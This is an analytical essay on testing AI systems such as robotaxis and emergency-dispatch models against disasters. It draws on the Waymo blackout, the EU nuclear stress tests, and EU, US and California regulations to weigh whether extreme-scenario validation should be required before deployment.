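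Waymo suspended its service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a register of robot incidents. The company said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand. The reduction probably limited how many cars were stranded, but Waymo fully suspended the service only after some were stuck.

Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of severe storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reports that the pause had no end date.

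Pausing the service early avoids a queue for remote advice, because the cars are already parked. It also leaves people without the service for days, perhaps for a storm that turns out to be mild. The blackout suggests that pausing early is worth some false alarms. Clearing hundreds of cars from the streets takes time, and the city received most reports about stalled cars after Waymo had suspended its service.

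But an early pause works only for hazards that somebody can forecast. An earthquake would strike with the whole fleet on the road and passengers on board, and the cars would have to clear the streets when the streets were hardest to use.

### Failures with a common cause

A backup can make a system far more reliable, but it helps much less if the same event can stop both. If a dispatch centre's main server is down one hour in 1,000 and its backup one hour in 100, and the two fail independently, both are down one hour in 100,000. If 5% of the main server's failures come from something that also stops the backup, such as a power cut, both are down about six hours in 100,000. These common-cause failures account for five of the six hours, so a backup that failed less often on its own would save at most one hour.

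Waymo lost power at its own facilities about two hours before its remote assistants fell behind. Remote assistance also depends on mobile networks, and many mobile masts have batteries that last only a few hours. In San Francisco the assistants could still communicate with the cars, but a longer outage might have cut them off when the queue was longest.

People can also fail through a common cause. According to SFMTA, the 911 centre received 3,978 calls on the day of the blackout instead of the usual 2,785, and the fire department had 58% more calls than on an average day. The same people also had to deal with stalled robotaxis. Each step in moving one takes a firefighter away from the fire. The firefighter first tries hand signals, then speaks to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they may release control so that the firefighter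 can drive it away.

The dispatch centre's managers could list what each fallback shares with the AI model:

| Fallback | What it shares with the model |
|---|---|
| A second server in the same building | Power, cooling, network and the building itself |
| A second model trained on the same calls | Unfamiliarity with earthquake injuries |
| Dispatchers at their usual desks | Telephone lines, screens and the same surge of calls |
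| A neighbouring city's centre | The mobile network, and perhaps the earthquake |
| Printed scripts and paper maps | Almost nothing, though somebody must know how to use them |

### People who have to take over

People who rely on AI for a task may lose the skill to do it alone. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres began using AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

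The doctors were experienced, so a fall of six percentage points in a few months is worrying. But the study was observational, and other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the difference.

New staff may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. In a test afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. A dispatch centre with a high staff turnover could find, five years after introducing its model, that few of its dispatchers have ever worked without one. (Neither study involved emergency calls, where the effect could be larger or smaller.)

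Even skilled people can fail when they have to take over suddenly. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots never regained control, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. Tesla's Autopilot also relies on the driver to watch the road and take over at any time. In the 11 accidents with parked emergency vehicles, the driver did not prevent the collision.

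Conformal sets on the dispatchers' screens could make a takeover less sudden. If dispatchers saw the typical set grow from one diagnosis to five, they might start relying on their script before the model switched off. Bellotti and Zhao argue that reliable measures of uncertainty could help people avoid trusting an AI system too much or too little. The sets could help even after they lost their 95% guarantee, provided that unfamiliar calls made them longer. If the model was confidently wrong, the sets would be short and dispatchers would get no warning from them.

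Regular practice is the obvious way to prevent lost skill, so the centre could switch off the model for one shift in 20. If managers chose those shifts at random, they could also measure whether the model was still helping, much as the Copenhagen trial did. However, callers on those shifts would miss whatever benefit the model provides.

### Testing fallbacks under full load

A fallback that works for one car or one call may fail for a thousand, so each needs a test at the volume a disaster would bring:

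| Fallback | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for unfamiliar inputs | Play it calls from disasters that its developers never saw, mixed into months of ordinary calls | Minutes until the alarm, and false alarms per month |
| Abstention | Run the reference earthquake at full volume | Calls passed to people per hour, compared with the number they can handle |
| Simple controller | Trigger the switch in the worst conditions, such as a flooded road with little grip | Whether it reaches a tolerable state in time |
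| Remote operators | Send simulated requests from the whole fleet to the real night shift | Longest wait, not just the average |
| Emergency hotline | Have several agencies phone during the operators' test | Time until a person answers and until the car moves |
| Backup power and networks | Cut the mains and the main data link for as long as a long outage would | What stops working, and when |
| Dispatchers with a script | Switch off the model without notice during a simulated surge | Emergencies recognised, and time to hand over |
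| Fleet pause | Order every car off the road at a busy hour | Time until the last car is parked out of the way |

Some of these tests would be dangerous or very disruptive on live services, but engineers can run most of them on copies of the system. A company could measure how long a fleet pause takes in one district before trying it across a city. The remote operators should be real people, because simulated ones don't get tired, misread camera images or need the supervisor's help.

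SFMTA asked regulators to require robotaxi companies to test their emergency plans in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through a scenario, and in on-road exercises when a public agency requests them. Tabletop exercises are good at revealing when two agencies each expect the other to move a stalled car. They would probably miss a 90-minute queue unless someone calculated the wait, and an on-road exercise with ten cars would be too small to create one.

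The tests also have to run together at least once. Waymo's remote assistants and its hotline might each have coped with a surge if the other had been quiet. A dispatch centre might pass a test of its backup power at night and a test of its script in the afternoon, then find during a power cut that the emergency lighting doesn't reach the shelf where the scripts are kept.

Real incidents can provide some of this testing if someone acts on the results. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times during another emergency and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

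## Should extreme-scenario validation be required before deployment?

A regulator might have prevented the failure of Waymo's emergency hotline during the San Francisco blackout by making a full-load test of it a condition of the company's permit. The argument for such a rule, covering any AI system that people rely on in emergencies, has four premises:

1. Much of the harm these systems can do falls in emergencies.
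2. Ordinary testing reveals little about how they will behave in one.
3. Extreme-scenario validation can supply the missing knowledge.
4. That knowledge is worth the delay and expense of getting it first.

The conclusion follows for a particular system only if all four are true of it, and each has a serious objection.

### Ordinary days and disasters

A system that handles disasters badly may still save more people on ordinary days than it ever harms. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 57 crashes with a serious injury or death at the rate Waymo gives for them, compared with about three at Waymo's own rate. Even if someone had died because of the ambulance delay during the blackout, the crashes avoided in everyday driving would outweigh that death many times over.

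That comparison leaves out disasters that haven't happened yet. No large earthquake has struck a city with thousands of robotaxis on its streets, so nobody can measure the harm they might do in one. The objection is also a stronger argument for keeping robotaxis on the road than against testing them harder, because testing reduces their everyday benefit only if it delays a release.

The premise is much stronger for other systems. Most of Google's earthquake alerts are for earthquakes that do little damage, so nearly all the good the system can do depends on how it performs in the few destructive ones. The invented dispatch centre is closer to the robotaxis, because only about one in 1,000 of its life-threatening calls comes from an earthquake. A regulator would therefore have to decide separately for each kind of system whether to require extreme-scenario validation.

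### Skill that carries over

AI systems that perform well in ordinary conditions sometimes also perform well in extreme ones. GraphCast forecast much of Dubai's record rain, AI ensembles beat a physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat, and Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark traffic signals on the day of the blackout. In these cases, it would have been largely right to trust the systems because of their ordinary scores.

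The same trust would have been misplaced in the FourCastNet model trained without strong cyclones, or in some of the intensive-care models that researchers tested on synthetic patients. Their ordinary scores also looked fine, so a developer could not have used such scores to tell whether a new system would handle extreme cases. Researchers found out that GraphCast could handle the Dubai case only by testing it.

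A model's scores under ordinary conditions are at best some evidence of how it will perform in a disaster, and almost no evidence of how the servers and dispatchers around it will.

### Endless scenarios and developers who train to the list

Testers can't run every combination of stresses, and if Koopman is right about the heavy tail, much of the risk lies in events that no list of required scenarios will contain. A developer who knows the list can also prepare only for what is on it, and honest developers may do this by accident. Volkswagen did it deliberately. US regulators announced in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions during it, while on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

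Certifying a system can itself cause harm. Jin and Lee (2025) warn in *Position*, a paper on AI safety, that developers who are overconfident in a one-off robustness result may wrongly assume their system is comprehensively safe.

These objections matter more if a regulator treats the test as proof of safety than if it uses the test to find faults. Passing a list of scenarios is weak evidence of safety, since a clean record in three disasters can't rule out a 60% chance of failure in the next one. But running the scenarios can be a very good way to find faults. The objections would apply to a rule that let a company stop looking for faults once it had passed 20 published scenarios. They mostly wouldn't apply if the rule kept some of the 20 scenarios secret and required the company to publish the severity curve and repair what broke.

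Testers can also assume that the power is off, without listing possible causes, and ask what happens next. European regulators took this approach with nuclear plants in 2011.

### The nuclear stress tests

Two weeks after the accident at Fukushima, EU leaders called for "stress tests" of every nuclear power plant in the Union. In May 2011, the national regulators, through the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group, and the European Commission agreed on what plant operators had to do.

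Every plant has a design basis, the set of events that its designers had to allow for, such as a flood of a certain height. The stress tests began where the design basis ended. Operators had to work out:

- how far an earthquake or flood could exceed the design basis before it damaged the fuel, and where the cliff edges were on the way;
- what would happen if the plant lost its outside power, then its backup generators, then its remaining sources of mains-type power;
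- what would happen if it lost the river or sea water that carries away its heat, or lost water and power together;
- how long staff would have in each case before the fuel was damaged, and what they could still do if it melted.

Operators had to assume these losses one after another, however improbable each was, so none could object that its generators would never all fail at once.

The operators reported by the end of October 2011. National regulators checked their work, and experts from other countries had reviewed the results by April 2012. In October 2012 the Commission reported that it had found no technical reason to close any plant, but that nearly all needed improvements. At 81 reactors, operators did not store emergency equipment where it would survive general devastation. Twenty-four reactors had no backup control room in case the main one became uninhabitable. At four, staff would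 have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling water. The Commission estimated that the improvements would cost €10 billion to €25 billion.

Operators bought mobile generators and pumps and strengthened their flood defences. The French regulator ordered a "hardened core" of equipment at each plant, built to survive events beyond the design basis. The operator EDF set up a rapid-response force to bring people and machinery to a damaged plant, but did not finish installing its extra diesel generators until about ten years after Fukushima. In 2014 the EU changed its nuclear safety law so that countries review one another's plants on a chosen topic at least every six years.

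This is good evidence that looking beyond the design basis finds real faults. The tests took about a year and found basic gaps in an industry that regulators had supervised for decades. They are much weaker evidence for delaying deployment, because the reactors kept running during the tests. The operators also did most of the analysis themselves, largely on paper, and the tests did not cover evacuation plans for nearby residents.

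Nuclear engineers had another advantage because they can calculate how fast water boils away in a reactor without cooling, whereas no equation gives a dispatch model's sensitivity to crush injuries. The method should suit the rest of the dispatch centre better. Its managers could assume the loss of the main server, then also the backup, the two data links in turn and half the staff, and write down at each step how many minutes would pass before a caller with a life-threatening emergency went unanswered. The exercise would take a few days and require a whiteboard and someone who knows the centre's cabling.

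### The price of waiting

The existing service may fail more badly than the untested system. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared policies for releasing driverless cars. Kalra and Groves found that allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers would save more lives under nearly all their assumptions than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. People die on the roads during the wait, and cars already in use can improve.

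The same reasoning applies to the invented dispatch centre. Suppose its model saves ten lives a year on ordinary days, and validating it against earthquakes takes six months. There is a 30% chance that the model has a hidden fault that would cause 40 deaths in an earthquake, and validation would find half of such faults. The city has an earthquake every ten years on average, and the centre will replace the model after five years.

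| Choice | Expected lives lost compared with having a validated model at once |
|---|---|
| Deploy now and never validate | 0.5 earthquakes × 30% × 50% × 40 = 3 |
| Validate for six months, then deploy | Half a year × 10 = 5 |
| Deploy now and validate during the first six months | 0.05 earthquakes × 30% × 50% × 40 = 0.3 |

The best choice in this case is to deploy the system now and validate it while it is in use, because an earthquake is unlikely to strike during the six months that validation takes. Validation is well worth doing, but delaying deployment until it is finished is worse than skipping it. If validation took less than about 3.6 months, waiting would be better than skipping it, though still not the best choice.

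The result depends almost entirely on the figure of ten lives saved. If the model saves nobody on ordinary days, waiting does no harm and the centre should validate first. This is possible, since neither the Copenhagen trial nor Seattle's Fire Department could show that callers were better off. A developer who argues that delay will lead to deaths should have evidence that the model saves lives.

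The third row also assumes that somebody does the work in the first six months and fixes the problems it reveals. Waymo had six months to fix its hotline before the blackout. Once a system is in use, its vendor has less reason to hurry, and its users may start to lose the skill of managing without it. A permit that expired unless the results arrived on time would give the vendor a reason to hurry, but it would do little to preserve users' skills.

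The effect of a validation requirement also depends on its pass mark. If dispatchers would identify 40% of life-threatening calls in an earthquake using their script and 50% with the model's help, a pass mark of 70% would block the model even though it would improve on current practice. Basing the pass mark on what staff achieve without the model avoids this problem, but only if their performance has been measured.

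### Validate first

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that because testing can easily miss problems in the most powerful general-purpose models, developers should have to demonstrate that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits. The experts who called on Seattle to suspend its triage tool until a public evaluation was complete wanted something similar on a smaller scale, although they asked for evaluation in general, not for a test against disasters.

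The best reason to require extreme-scenario validation before deployment is that the regulator has more leverage then. A developer must satisfy the regulator before earning anything from the system, whereas after release the regulator has to take away something people already use. The argument is most convincing where a fault would go unnoticed and affect everyone at once, as when an earthquake alert gives ten million people too little information.

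Nobody can meet a strict requirement for extreme-scenario validation, because real disasters are too rare to supply a long record without failures. Supporters of a requirement therefore have to accept other evidence, such as simulations, fault injection and a simple fallback that engineers can check completely, and specify how much is enough.

### Deploy in stages

California issues permits for driverless vehicles in stages. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage and heavy vehicles 500,000. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe, according to the same article. CDLLife reports that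 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can later restrict a company's fleet size, and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive.

In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend trials of AI's effects on mental health with a cautious, graduated rollout, "as in clinical trials". The reasoning applies more generally, because real use brings conditions that no tester thought of, and a small release limits how many people those conditions can hurt.

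In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order came after robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The cars could still operate elsewhere, so the restriction matched the fault fairly closely.

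But conditions like these usually come after something has gone wrong. NHTSA did not identify a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews until July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). An ambulance in San Francisco had been stuck behind a driverless car seven months earlier.

Stages measured in miles also provide very little evidence about disasters. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is 5,500 times the 50,000 that California requires, and even the larger figure concerned ordinary driving. Small stages miss failures that occur only at scale. Fifty cars can't create the kind of queue that overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants. A regulator who relies on stages would need to repeat the load test before each increase in fleet size, using simulated requests in place of those from cars not yet deployed.

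### Prepare to be surprised

Other researchers think that lists of scenarios will always be incomplete, and that organisations should put more of their effort into adapting. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, helped found resilience engineering, the study of how people keep complicated systems working when plans fail. In *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018), he argues that every system has a limited capacity to respond and that surprises will keep testing its limits, so it needs to be able to extend that capacity. A dispatch centre can do so if it has people in reserve, notices early that it is running out of them and has neighbours willing to lend more.

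San Francisco's mayor improvised in this way when he called Waymo's chief executive during the blackout. The call was sensible, but relying on such calls is a poor system because few cities could count on reaching a chief executive, who can take only one call at a time.

Jin and Lee go further and want AI systems to be "antifragile", a term from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb for things that get better under stress instead of merely surviving it. They propose exposing systems to rare events under controlled conditions throughout their working life, and continuously monitoring for new threats.

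Their argument that surprises are inevitable starts from the gap between the world and somebody's picture of it. The robustness gap is the value of the best possible plan minus the value of the plan that looks best in the mistaken picture, with both values measured in the real world. For example, a dispatch centre has to choose between two plans for an earthquake:

| Plan | Callers saved, as managers imagine it | Callers saved in reality |
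|---|---|---|
| Keep using the model | 100 | 40 |
| Switch to the printed script | 98 | 97 |

The managers keep the model, and the gap between the best plan and the one they choose is 97 − 40 = 57 lives. Jin and Lee show that this gap must be at least c − (δ + ε). Here c is how badly the managers misjudge the plan they choose (60), δ is how much better that plan looks to them than the best plan (2), and ε is how far they misjudge the best plan (1). The gap must therefore be at least 60 − 3 = 57. More practice with either plan on ordinary days would not close it, because the managers' mistake is about earthquakes.

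This is a useful way to describe the problem, but it doesn't show that disaster is inevitable. The theorem behind it shows that in any setting with at least three possible states and two steps, someone could hold beliefs wrong enough to cause a disaster, but not that a particular developer does. Jin and Lee make a stronger point when they say that once-in-a-decade events are almost certain over long periods. An event with a 10% chance of happening each year has a 96% chance of happening at least once in 30 years.

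Jin and Lee accept the objection that AI systems should not be tried out on people in danger. They want stress-testing done in simulation or on a small scale, where a failure is recoverable, and they describe their approach as a complement to conventional safeguards. This puts them close to those who want extreme scenarios tested. They differ largely on timing, because they would keep testing for as long as the system is in use and would give little weight to a pass before release.

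Adaptation also has practical difficulties. Managers tend to cut spare capacity because it looks like waste until it is needed, and a regulator can't inspect "readiness for anything" as easily as a test result. An examiner could measure some of this readiness by giving staff an emergency they have never rehearsed, without notice, and timing how long they take to recognise that their usual procedure isn't working.

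Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues moved partway towards this view in 2026. They added societal resilience, meaning society's preparation for failures and misuse, as a fourth main area of AI safety research because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They kept the other three, which include assessing risks before deployment.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid or prioritizes their dispatch, or triages emergency patients.

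The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a program as high-risk if it listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and assists the call-taker, even though a person makes the decision. They exclude software that only transcribes calls, such as a tool for poor-quality lines and panicked callers. They also exclude AI that manages the network carrying emergency calls, and general disaster forecasting with no link to dispatch. These exclusions make sense if the aim is to regulate decisions about people, but they fit disasters less well, because transcription and networks are among the first things an earthquake would strain.

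For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 9*, a consolidated text of the Act's rules on risk management, requires developers to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system as intended. They must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The article doesn't mention extreme conditions, but it implies testing for them where a disaster is reasonably foreseeable, as an earthquake surely is in Athens or Lisbon. However, a developer could meet a threshold of 90% sensitivity on a year of ordinary calls, or exclude major disasters from the system's intended purpose.

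The Act's rules on backups are softer. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the word "may" in both places leaves them free to choose something else.

Technical standards will settle much of what this means in practice. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law treats developers who follow the official standards as having met its requirements. If those standards cover surges and power cuts, the law will in effect cover them too.

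The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because Annex III lists them, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as regulated products, which can include triage tools that count as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public dispatch centre that installs a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

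### What American rules require

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets conditions for federal agencies' own use of AI. It presumes that AI is "high-impact" if agencies base decisions on it in safety-critical parts of the emergency services. Before using such a system, agencies must test it in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". They must also assess its impact against their existing process and have someone who did not develop the system review that assessment.

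Monitoring after deployment must be able to detect "unforeseen circumstances", and an agency must provide a suitable fail-safe "when practicable". These requirements therefore cover extreme scenarios only by implication, and the word "expected" directs testers towards ordinary conditions.

The memorandum also addresses the concern about delay by letting an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify each waiver in writing and review it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt from most of the requirements. These exceptions are reasonable for a test of a few weeks, but an agency could use a waiver to avoid finding out how its system behaves in a disaster.

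California's rules for driverless vehicles come closest to describing the problem. The DMV adopted them on 28 April 2026, and the provisions on emergencies took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* states that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one of the dispatchers' calls to Waymo had lasted 53 minutes.

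Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles electronically. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out, and must update their plans for dealing with emergency crews every year. In October the state added a penalty for companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). A 30-minute delay is too long for a patient in cardiac arrest.

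These rules set numbers that testers can check, which the European and federal texts do not. But a company can answer every call within 30 seconds for a year and still fail to do so when three agencies phone during a blackout. It can also order 800 cars out of a district within two minutes, but the streets may be too full for them to leave.

| | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 | California's vehicle rules |
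|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Emergency-call, dispatch and triage AI | Federal agencies' own AI | Driverless vehicles |
| Testing before use | Yes, against thresholds set in advance | Yes, except for pilots and waivers | Yes, by mileage and a safety case |
| Backup or fallback | Redundancy is one option | A fail-safe, when practicable | Prompt answers to emergency crews and manual override |
| Extreme conditions | Implied where reasonably foreseeable | Implied, mainly in monitoring | Emergencies named, but no level of severity |

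None of the three covers the triage tool that Seattle uses to sort its own calls. A city in that position can still set the requirement itself. Its contract could require the vendor to run the tool at ten times the normal number of calls, with poor audio and one data link cut, and to show the dispatchers the results before the city makes its final payment.
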